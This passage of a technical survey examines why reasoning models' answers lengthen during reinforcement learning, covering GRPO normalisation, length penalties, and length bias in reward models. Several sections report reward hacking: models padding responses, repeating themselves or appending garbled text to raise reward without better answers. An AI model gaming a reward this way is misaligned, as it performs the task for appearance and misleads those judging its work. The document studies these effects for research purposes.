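Answers got shorter on problems that the model could sometimes solve. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, with starting success rates between 16% and 37.5%. In every set, under both PPO and GRPO, length fell as accuracy rose. In another run, they trained the 7B model with PPO on only eight MATH problems. Its answers on MATH-500 fell from 3,718 to 2,041 tokens, and accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 90.3%. On science and engineering questions, its answers fell from 1,093 to 701 tokens, while accuracy rose from 50.7%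 to 58.1%. Neither experiment used a reward that penalized length.

### The dispute over the divisor

Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues looked only at the denominator. A longer answer has more tokens to divide by, but also more to add up, so the sum grows with the divisor. In the four-answer example, the two effects cancel exactly, so both wrong answers have a total weight of −1.

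The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't justify dividing by length. To raise the expected reward, training should multiply the sum of an answer's token log-probabilities by its advantage. GRPO also divides by the answer's length, as if the short wrong answer had an advantage of −0.01 and the long one −0.001. The sum grows with length in the correct gradient too, so the divisor causes the distortion. The objection does correct the looser claim that long wrong answers get a smaller total penalty than short ones. GRPO gives them the same total penalty, but long wrong answers should get a larger one.

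Fatemi and colleagues also predict that GRPO lengthens answers that have negative advantages, but they derive this from the probability of the end marker. They prove that lowering this probability reduces the loss when the advantage is negative, and that raising it reduces the loss when the advantage is positive. This holds with or without length normalisation, so Dr. GRPO would not remove the effect.

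In GRPO, however, the advantages within a group add up to zero. Right answers make the model more likely to stop where they stopped, and wrong answers make it less likely to stop where they did. PPO's advantages don't have to balance this way, so if all the answers are wrong, all of them can make stopping less likely.

If all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, their advantages are zero. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model with GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Only the KL penalty still affected training, and they suspect that shorter answers incurred a smaller penalty. PPO had lengthened answers when the model failed every time, so the pressure toward longer answers that they describe is not a general property of reinforcement learning.

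In *RL in Name Only*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, to see which answers make training lengthen the output. Under GRPO, right answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first shortened and then grew substantially. A simpler method that raised the probability of right answers and lowered that of wrong ones had the same effect. When they trained only on right answers, the growth largely disappeared.

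This fits the view that penalties on wrong answers drive the growth. But wrong answers became rarer during training, so those that remained probably came from harder problems. The model trained only on right answers also solved fewer of the test puzzles, 54% compared with 71% under GRPO.

Samineni and colleagues attribute longer answers to the combination of spreading credit evenly over tokens and scaling by length. Spreading credit evenly would not by itself produce the bias that Liu and colleagues describe, since Dr. GRPO does that too.

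### Is this growth reward hacking?

Fatemi and colleagues attribute the length growth to how the loss uses the reward, not to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn more reward. Their run on four unsolved problems supports this distinction, because the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, so the model can't have found a way to earn more.

The distinction depends on how the developers set up training. Fatemi and colleagues did not discount later rewards. If they had, a penalty at the end of an answer would have counted for less the longer the model delayed it. Writing more would then have improved the total that PPO optimises without improving the answer. That would be much closer to reward hacking, even with a perfectly accurate check.

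Fatemi and colleagues go further and claim that any noticeable change in length during training must come from minimising the loss rather than from a tendency to reason more. But the two explanations are compatible, because minimising the loss also makes useful checking more common. Answers that contain it are more often right and so get a positive advantage. Fatemi and colleagues accept part of this. In their account, penalties first make the model write more, the longer text sometimes reaches a correct answer, and training then reinforces it. Length that began as a side effect can therefore become useful, so knowing how it began does not show whether it still helps.

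### Opposite directions in the same setup

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* compares GRPO with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which uses one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one for each token. The researchers trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with each method and changed only the loss. The model's answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

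GRPO and GSPO both average the loss over the tokens of each answer. But GSPO clips whole answers at a time, and with the usual settings it drops more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and the averaging favors the short ones among them. According to the paper, the same bias is minor in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance.

The paper's own method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the averaging. In two text models, this made answers longer:

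| Model | GSPO: length | LUSPO: length | GSPO: AIME 2024 | LUSPO: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing length normalisation shortened wrong answers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues but lengthened answers in the LUSPO experiment. The two results are compatible if wrong answers had more influence on the update in the first experiment and right answers had more in the second. "Length-unbiased" describes the weights in the loss, not whether answers will grow. The accuracy gains don't prove that the additional tokens helped, since LUSPO also changed how much the model learned from each answer.

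Changing the training problems could also reverse the trend. GSPO shortened answers when the vision-language model trained on a broad set of science and diagram questions. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems, answers grew longer under the same loss. They attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning that these problems require.

The way training splits its batches can also affect answer length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by collecting answers to 512 prompts and then updating the model on 32 prompts at a time. Length and benchmark scores both fell. When they collected answers to 64 prompts at a time and made one update per batch, length rose steadily and scores did not fall. They suspect the repeated updates widened a mismatch between the software that generated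 the answers and the software that trained the model on them.

Plain GRPO, whose loss divides by length, does not lengthen answers in every task and can also shorten them drastically. Yu and colleagues found that in audio reasoning it reduced the average response almost to nothing, because the model learned to answer without writing out its reasoning.

### Tokens per correct answer

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes length drift as a pattern in which the median answer keeps getting longer while the share of correct answers levels off, typically between training steps 100 and 200. Verma recommends tracking the number of tokens per correct answer, which rises when a model writes more without solving more problems.

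In the invented padding run, answers grew from 400 to 800 tokens while accuracy stayed at 50%, so tokens per correct answer doubled from 800 to 1,600. In the checking run, length grew by the same amount and accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, but tokens per correct answer still went up, from 800 to about 1,140. The measure rises whenever length grows by a larger proportion than accuracy, even if the extra tokens raised accuracy. A rise is a good reason to inspect a run, but it isn't enough to identify the cause.

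Verma's explanation conflicts with that of Liu and colleagues. Verma blames losses that average over all the tokens in a batch, and recommends averaging within each answer first, which is the original GRPO rule that Dr. GRPO was designed to replace. Verma also suggests Dr. GRPO as a remedy, although the two remedies weight long answers in opposite ways.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show why each rule can cause problems. Suppose a group has four right answers of 1,500 tokens and four wrong ones of 500. If the loss averages over all 8,000 tokens, the right answers carry three quarters of the weight, so the model learns mostly from them. This matches Verma's complaint that such a loss favors wordy correct answers. If the wrong answers are the long ones, they carry three quarters of the weight, and the penalties on them dominate. Averaging within each answer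 restores the balance between right and wrong answers, but gives each token in a long answer less weight.

In tests with two small models, neither rule was consistently more accurate. On one dataset, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy peaked at 49.5% with averaging within answers and 48.8% with averaging over all tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the peaks were 35.8% and 36.0%. Huang and colleagues report that averaging over all tokens works relatively well when answer lengths vary widely, but performs worse when right and wrong answers differ greatly in length.

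Nohara and colleagues saw the weakness of Verma's first remedy when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they averaged within answers, the model's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones, and training was unstable. A model that had already learned to write long reasoning trained stably under the same rule. Its answers to any one prompt varied much less in length, so dividing by length distorted the weight given to each answer less.

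### How much growth can the objective explain?

The training objective's share of the length growth ranges from none to all, depending on the run. In the PPO run on four unsolved problems, no answer earned more than any other, so the growth must have come from the training procedure. Zeng and colleagues trained ten models without length normalisation, and nine still wrote longer answers, so normalisation can't explain any of that growth. The GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs by Liu and colleagues fall in between. Answers grew in both runs at first, and a gap opened once the reward levelled off. That gap is the best available estimate of the effect of normalisation, but it applies to small models and combines two changes to the loss.

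Length growth without a gain in accuracy doesn't have to come from normalisation either. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and tracked a fixed set of problems that the starting model solved nearly every time. Accuracy on these problems stayed about the same, but answers were 21% longer after 240 steps and 43% longer after 400 than the shortest average length that had met an accuracy threshold. Repeated phrases and words associated with self-correction became more common.

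Wan and colleagues explain this as spillover from harder problems. When all the answers to an easy problem are right, their advantages are zero, so they contribute nothing to the update that would keep the solution short. Updates from hard problems still change the same network, and the lengthening carries over to easy problems. Training only on hard problems raised the excess to 54%, which supports this account. However, the experiment did not vary the normalisation, so it can't show how much normalisation contributed to the lengthening on hard problems.

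The reward can also treat right and wrong answers differently. In one run in *Residual Advantage* (2026), right answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while most wrong ones ran to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The reward deducted points for length only from right answers, which could explain the gap. The bias that Liu and colleagues describe would produce a similar gap, so we can't tell from the gap alone whether the loss also contributed.

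The share of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's length growth that came from the training objective is unknown. GRPO's length normalisation could have lengthened its wrong answers, but the published length curve averages right and wrong answers. Results from models with a few billion parameters don't give a percentage that can be applied to a far larger one. Estimating the share would require a second run at the same scale with only the normalisation changed, and separate length curves for right and wrong answers to the same problems.

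## Do the gains survive when length is penalised?

A length penalty lowers the reward for long answers. Developers use it to save money, but researchers can also use it as an experiment by training one copy of a model with the penalty and one without it. If the penalised copy improves just as much with short answers, the improvement did not require longer ones.

If the improvement disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the penalty may have removed reasoning that the model needed or disrupted training in some other way. Even if the improvement survives, the extra length may have been useful. Suppose one model learns to check its sums, while a penalised copy learns to get them right the first time, and both end at 70%. The growth wasn't necessary to reach that score, but the first model's checks may still be improving its accuracy.

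### Taking length away from a reasoning model

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalised length only in right answers. Their training maximises the average of

$$\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*(x)\}\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(y)-\text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}\right)\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if the answer *y* to problem *x* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

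For example, suppose α is 0.2 and the right answers to a problem average 2,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 500. A right answer then earns 0.95 at 1,500 tokens, 0.90 at 2,000 and 0.85 at 2,500. A right answer earns at least 0.8 however long it is, while a wrong answer earns 0. The formula compares each answer only with others to the same problem, so answers to hard problems can be longer without a larger penalty.

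Arora and Zanette trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-AI had made both by training Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so they already wrote long chains of thought. Across five test sets, the 7B model could work with about half the tokens for a loss of less than 5% in accuracy. The savings depended heavily on the difficulty of the problems:

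| Test set | Fewer tokens | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 65% | 1.7 points |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 37% | 2.2 points |
| AIME 2024 (hardest) | 16% | 3.3 points |

Most of the reasoning on easy problems was evidently unnecessary. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page, while a length-penalised model used only a few tokens. The loss on AIME is harder to judge because the test has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is a single problem.

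The penalty didn't cause all of the reduction in length, since answers to the MATH and AIME problems also became shorter when α was zero. Arora and Zanette traced this to the training software's division of the loss by answer length, the bias that Dr. GRPO removes. Without that division, training with α at zero left the length unchanged.

This experiment shortened the answers of models that had already learned to reason. A model might need to write long answers while it learns a method, but much shorter ones afterwards. A test of whether the growth was needed would need to apply the penalty from the start of training, while answers are still short.

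### A chat model whose answers stayed short

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* includes an experiment of this kind. Its method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward *R* by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

$$\hat R=R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the length of the answer and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. If α is 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice that length keeps 60%.

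The simpler alternative is to subtract a fixed amount per token. But then a short bad answer scores higher than a long bad one, so the policy can raise its reward by writing less without improving its answers. When the researchers tried subtraction at several strengths, length fell quickly and the task reward fell with it. With a multiplicative penalty, an answer with zero reward gains nothing from being short. Penalising length only in right answers also removes the incentive to shorten wrong ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that this restriction had made training more stable in earlier work, though nobody had established why.

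For the chat experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with their reasoning mode switched off, against a learned reward model. They tested both models on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores here are not corrected for length, but the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
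|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 at 1,139 tokens | 40.1 at 737 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8 at 2,374 tokens | 33.9 at 1,993 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 at 1,377 tokens | 44.1 at 859 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 at 1,171 tokens | 50.2 at 778 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6 at 2,343 tokens | 53.5 at 1,670 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 at 1,178 tokens | 55.8 at 765 tokens |

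With GR³, the 8B model's Arena-Hard-Auto score rose by 15.6 points while its average answer length stayed about the same as before training. The score is not corrected for length, but a judge's preference for long answers can hardly explain that gain.

The 4B model trained with ordinary GRPO gained 19 points on the uncorrected score but lost six on the length-controlled score. The correction may be too harsh on its answers, which had become almost three times as long. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the GR³ model, which improved on both scores with only a modest increase in length.

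The penalty in the chat runs was also tiny. With α at 0.00133, an answer twice the average length lost only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. This was probably enough because GRPO divides advantages by the spread of the group's rewards, so when several answers score almost the same, a very small deduction decides which of them training reinforces. The fact that such a small penalty was enough also suggests that the text ordinary GRPO added earned very little extra reward.

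During training with GR³, however, answers grew at first and then shrank. The finished model didn't need longer answers, but the temporary growth may have helped it learn.

A penalty can also change which part of a response grows. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty kept its chain of thought at about the same length, while the answer after it grew rapidly. With the penalty, both parts grew moderately. The researchers describe the growth without the penalty as reward hacking. Measuring only total length would have hidden this difference, because the penalised model wrote shorter answers but longer reasoning than the unpenalised one.

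### The same method on mathematics and code

GR³ also worked when the reward came from automatic checks. The table gives results for a 7B model, again one that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% at 13,213 tokens | 57.1% at 11,079 tokens | 60.1% at 7,923 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% at 14,032 tokens | 44.7% at 12,540 tokens | 46.9% at 8,582 tokens |
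| MATH-500 | 92.1% at 3,994 tokens | 92.1% at 5,006 tokens | 94.0% at 1,764 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 37.7% at 11,496 tokens | 42.4% at 10,956 tokens | 41.6% at 7,504 tokens |

These scores don't come from a judge, so they need no correction for length. On MATH-500, ordinary GRPO made answers about 1,000 tokens longer without improving accuracy. On the other three tests, answers became shorter even without the penalty, so the gains there didn't depend on longer answers. But the model already used thousands of tokens of reasoning per problem before this training, and even the GR³ version still used nearly 8,000 on AIME 2024.

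*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* suggests that GR³ outperforms ordinary GRPO because shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but they varied the penalty strength, α, on a 1.5B model. When α was 1, answers became much shorter but accuracy improved less. Lowering α below 0.33 made answers longer without consistently making them more accurate.

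Other ways of controlling length did worse. The paper also tested four public models that other groups had trained from the same 7B model to reason briefly. These models scored between 35.6% and 39.3% on AIME 2025, while the original model scored 39.4%. Each group used its own training recipe, so the length control may not be the cause of the lower scores.

Length growth is easiest to dismiss as unnecessary on problems the model already solves. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning gave increasingly long responses to simple questions, as Wan and colleagues saw in a much smaller model, and calls this "length inertia". In another run, a loose format rule let the model add endless garbled text after its answer, so length rose sharply while the reward stayed flat. A stricter rule that the response must end right after the answer stopped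 this without a length penalty.

### When the penalty itself does the damage

In Arora and Zanette's experiments, one length penalty fails because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, not because of how much reasoning the model needs. Suppose all the answers to a problem are right, so their rewards differ only because of length and are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer's reward is then α/2 above the average, and the standard deviation is α/√12. The ratio is √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α, so on such problems a penalty meant to be mild favours short answers as strongly as a severe one.

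When Arora and Zanette tried this division with α at only 0.05, length and accuracy both dropped sharply. The same penalty without the division preserved most of the accuracy, so the first run alone could wrongly suggest that the model needed its long reasoning.

This problem may also explain why the penalty did poorly in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. After 800 steps, a 1.5B model trained with it scored about 41% on AIME 2024, about the same as with ordinary GRPO. But on MATH-500 it scored 76.0% with α at 0.01 and 60.5% with α at 0.2, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. The paper attributes the lower scores to the standard deviation of the lengths in the penalty formula. On an easy problem, the right answers are all about equally long, so a few extra tokens count as a large excess.

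That is plausible, but according to the paper, its experiments used the standard GRPO advantage, which includes the division that Arora and Zanette warned against. The two penalised models averaged 1,349 and 1,265 tokens on MATH-500, although one α was 20 times the other. We would expect such similar lengths if the division had largely cancelled α. The training also lasted eight times as long as Arora and Zanette's.

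A length penalty can also teach a model to take shortcuts. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees around the origin, one of these penalised models wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. This kind of shortcut shows up on MATH-500 because it makes the answer wrong, but shortcuts are harder to notice on tasks outside the test. For example, a model that has learned to be brief in mathematics may skim a document for spelling mistakes instead of checking each word, or leave out parts of a program it should have copied. If its test score is unchanged, the model has kept the skills the test measures but may have lost others.

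### Many penalties, one training setup

Nohara and colleagues trained a series of models that differed in how strongly training controlled the length of their answers. Comparing only one penalised model with one unpenalised model can't show how much length is useful. The starting models were R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. For each starting model and type of task, every run used the same problems, number of training steps and limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer.

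On R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they compared two ways of averaging the loss without a penalty and three ways of favoring short answers. One was Arora and Zanette's penalty. Another, DRPO, gives short right answers more weight in the update. The third, called Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), uses the reward

$$\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*(x)\}-\beta\,\text{len}(y)\,\max\big(\text{acc}(x),\,1/G\big)$$

where acc(*x*) is the share of the *G* answers to the problem that are right, and β sets the strength. With 16 answers per problem, each token costs 15 times as much on a problem that the model solves 15 times as on one that it solves once. The two Qwen3 models trained only with ALP at various strengths and with an unpenalised baseline.

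In many of these series, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B showed this pattern on all four mathematics benchmarks and on the code benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base showed it most clearly on AIME 2024, where the best penalised model scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised one scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. A moderate penalty therefore added to the gain, while strong penalties reduced accuracy.

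Qwen3-1.7B was an exception. Among its penalised runs, accuracy peaked mildly at intermediate length on three of the four benchmarks, but the unpenalised model matched or slightly exceeded that peak. On AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The extra length had hurt the same Qwen3-4B-Base models on the previous year's competition. Nohara and colleagues suggest that on the harder problems, even the models' longest answers had not reached the point where more length hurts.

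They tested two other explanations using R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Raising the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't change the pattern, which suggests that long answers weren't failing because they ran out of room. When every run had the same computing time, the strongly penalised models still did worse, even though they completed more training steps. Training on fewer tokens therefore probably doesn't explain why short answers failed.

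The exact position of the peak is less certain. On a test of 30 problems, the gap between 24.7% and 19.5% is about one and a half problems. Sampling 64 answers to each problem reduces chance variation in the answers but not in training. Picking the best of several penalty strengths after seeing the scores also gives the penalised models an advantage over a single baseline.

### Better majorities, more scattered answers

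Nohara and colleagues then asked why accuracy falls when answers get very long. For each problem, they grouped a model's answers by final result or, for code, by the programs' outputs on a set of test inputs. The most common result is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the mode is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of answers that differ from the mode, which measures how widely the answers scatter.

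In an invented example, two models answer three problems ten times each.

| | Model with medium-length answers | Model with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 right | 8 right, 2 different wrong results |
| Problem B | 9 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 3 different wrong results |
| Problem C | 2 right, 8 with the same wrong result | 4 right, 6 different wrong results |
| Accuracy of single answers | 21 of 30 (70%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
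| Mode accuracy | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Mode leakage | 10% | 37% |

The model with long answers is right less often, but its most common final answer is correct on every problem. On problem C, most of the medium-length answers make the same mistake. The long answers avoid it, but many go wrong in some other way.

The trained models behaved similarly. Mode accuracy generally kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or begun to fall. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, mode leakage rose steadily with length. For the other two models, it was lowest near the best length and high for both short and long answers. Very short answers varied because the model had not converged on any result, and their mode was often wrong, whereas very long answers varied around a mode that was usually right.

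A likely reason is that extra reasoning gives the model a chance to correct mistakes that most of its attempts would otherwise share, but also gives each attempt more chances to make a new mistake or abandon a correct result. Correcting the shared mistakes makes the most common answer correct more often. The new mistakes lead to many different answers, so any single wrong answer rarely becomes more common than the correct one. Nohara and colleagues measured the scatter but did not trace it to particular steps in the reasoning.

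Which model is better therefore depends on how people use it. The medium-length model would do better for someone who asks once, but the long one may do better for someone who samples many answers and takes the most common. A test that samples only one answer per question would not detect what the longer training had improved.

### Rewarding length instead

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, rewarding a two-billion-parameter Qwen model for writing more. The model answers questions about images and had already been trained to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning for correct answers and proper format raised its accuracy on the CV-Bench benchmark from 55.6% to 66.0%, but its reasoning became short and generic.

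To encourage deeper reasoning, Zhou and colleagues added 0.001 to the reward for every token, so 500 extra tokens earned half as much reward as a correct answer. Responses became much longer while accuracy stayed about the same, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. In one response, the model listed places where a giraffe was not standing relative to a person, and repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

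In another run, Zhou and colleagues started from the base model, which had no instruction training, and didn't reward length. This time, length and accuracy rose together, as they had for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and accuracy reached 59.5%. The instruction-trained model had scored higher with short responses. The comparison is rough because the starting models differed, but it shows that a good score on this benchmark didn't require long reasoning.

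*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried five ways of encouraging longer answers. One added the answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. Others changed which problems or answers the model learned from. All five lengthened the answers, but accuracy suffered in four. It did not suffer in the same way in the fifth, which rewarded words such as "wait" and "verify" up to a cap of 20.

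The clip ratio, the share of answers cut off at the length limit, rose as the answers grew. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers that never reached a result, so the experiment can't show that the longer reasoning was itself worse.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used length-dependent rewards more selectively. They first trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to imitate long reasoning, then ran PPO with a reward of 1 for right answers. The chains of thought grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell. The researchers then switched to a "cosine reward", which varies smoothly with length so that right answers earn more if they are short and wrong answers lose less if they are long. For example, a right answer might earn 1 if it is very short and 0.5 if it is close to the limit, while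 a wrong answer might lose 1 if it is very short and 0.5 if it is close to the limit. This is meant to make the model work longer when it is less likely to be right.

This rule kept length and training accuracy much steadier and improved benchmark results. When Yeo and colleagues reversed it for right answers, so that longer ones earned more, length rose sharply. Lowering the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones also lengthened the reasoning. They interpret this as learned caution, since the model must be more confident before stopping is worth the risk.

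The cosine reward still had a loophole. When the model couldn't solve a problem, it could still reduce the penalty by writing more, whatever the text contained. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated sequences of words. This worked best when applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole answer.

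The effect of a length reward on vision models seems to depend on the task. In *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025), such a reward made a model worse at identifying types of aircraft, although its reasoning looked more coherent. The effect differed on more complex tasks. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) found that shorter reasoning gave higher accuracy when models distinguished similar categories. Recognising an aircraft depends mostly on seeing the right details, which further text does little to help.

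*Video-R1* (2025) reports the opposite for questions about videos. Without a length reward, the model's responses became shorter during training, and its average benchmark score was lower. With the reward, responses grew and then levelled off. The researchers guess that the reward kept the model from losing a habit of careful reasoning.

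## Can a reward be split into length and quality?

A length penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every token, whether or not the token improved the response. Other methods try to find the part of the reward that comes from length and remove only that part. This is hard because a reward is a single number. A score of 5 could be 4 points for quality and 1 for length, or 2 and 3, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. So every method of splitting it needs an extra assumption, usually about how a score for quality alone would behave.

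### A reward model with two outputs

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds the split into the reward model. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and its last layer adds them up with learned weights to get the score. ODIN's last layer has two sets of weights, one for a quality score *r*_Q and one for a length score *r*_L. The model learns from preference pairs in the usual way, using the sum of the two scores.

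That alone would separate nothing, because moving points from one score to the other leaves the sum unchanged. The researchers therefore added a second term for training to minimise:

$$|\rho(r_Q,\text{len})|-\rho(r_L,\text{len})$$

Here ρ is the correlation between a score and answer length within a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score rises linearly with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with length. A third term pushes the two sets of weights to use different features. After fitting, the researchers discarded the length score and trained the policy on the quality score alone.

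The model was fitted to about 22,000 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant project. In the held-out pairs, people preferred the longer answer 66% of the time.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy where people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy where people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

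The correlation disappeared, and accuracy fell by one point. That is a much better result than Singhal and colleagues got by discarding pairs on WebGPT, where accuracy fell almost to chance.

In the last row, where people preferred the shorter answer, the quality score still ranked the longer one first more than half the time. Across all pairs, it picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. So the score lost its correlation with length but kept most of its tendency to rank the longer of two answers first. This is probably because the added term measures correlation with length separately among the preferred answers and among the rejected ones, and never compares two answers to the same prompt. That comparison matters because a policy improves by finding which answers to a prompt score higher.

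The quality score was still a better training signal. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best ones at each average length, with GPT-4 as the judge. From about 210 tokens upward, policies trained on the quality score beat those trained on the ordinary reward model, even though the latter had more tuning and used length penalties. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's, though they were instructed to value brevity.

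ODIN assumes that true quality has no correlation with length. Its quality score therefore gives too little credit for thoroughness when good answers have to be long, as does a length-corrected win rate. Lamparth and colleagues note that a less compute-intensive method makes the same assumption. It fits a curve of average reward against length after training and subtracts that curve from the reward.

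It is also hard to say when a correction has gone far enough without knowing how strongly reward should correlate with length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method lowered the correlation on the benchmark RM-Bench from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared. Some of the remaining correlation may exist because longer responses are sometimes better, so the method may have removed more of the bias than the small drop suggests.

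### Removing a direction inside the reward model

A stricter test changes the length and keeps the correctness fixed. *One Bias After Another* took grade-school problems from GSM8K and used a small Llama model to write a right and a wrong solution for each. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The model then expanded the right solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the result. A reward model without length bias should rank the right solution above the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion.

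To correct the bias, the researchers looked at the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers *h* from which its last layer calculates the score. They averaged this state over the verbose right solutions, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that points from concise to verbose. They then removed that direction from the state for any new answer:

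$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights *w*, the original score equals the new score plus a length component, (*w*·*p*)(*p*·*h*). The factor *p*·*h* measures how strongly the model represents the answer as verbose, and the sign of *w*·*p* determines whether verbosity raises or lowers the score.

The table shows how often each of five reward models ranked the right solution above the wrong one, before and after the correction.

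| Reward model | Concise right solution | Verbose right solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older model has the familiar bias toward length. Its accuracy was no better than chance on concise solutions, and its 83.7% accuracy on verbose ones came from their length. Removing the length direction brought accuracy back near chance, so the model's scores did not reflect quality on these problems.

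The four newer models have the opposite bias. They ranked the right solution first less often when it was verbose, with drops of 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* suggests that this went too far. The correction closed most of the gap in three of the four models, but the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. A reward model might reasonably give a lower score to a solution that uses nearly three times as many words as it needs, but it should still score that solution above a wrong one.

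These results are compatible with the positive correlations between length and score that the same paper found in newer reward models, because a reward model can give higher scores to longer answers overall and still penalise wordiness. The correlations come from RewardBench2, a benchmark of varied questions where longer answers may often contain more information, whereas the extra words in the GSM8K test add nothing. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removing the length direction raised the correlation on RewardBench2 from 0.267 to 0.305. A method that aimed for zero correlation would have worsened that model's error by further lowering the scores of long answers that it already penalised too much.

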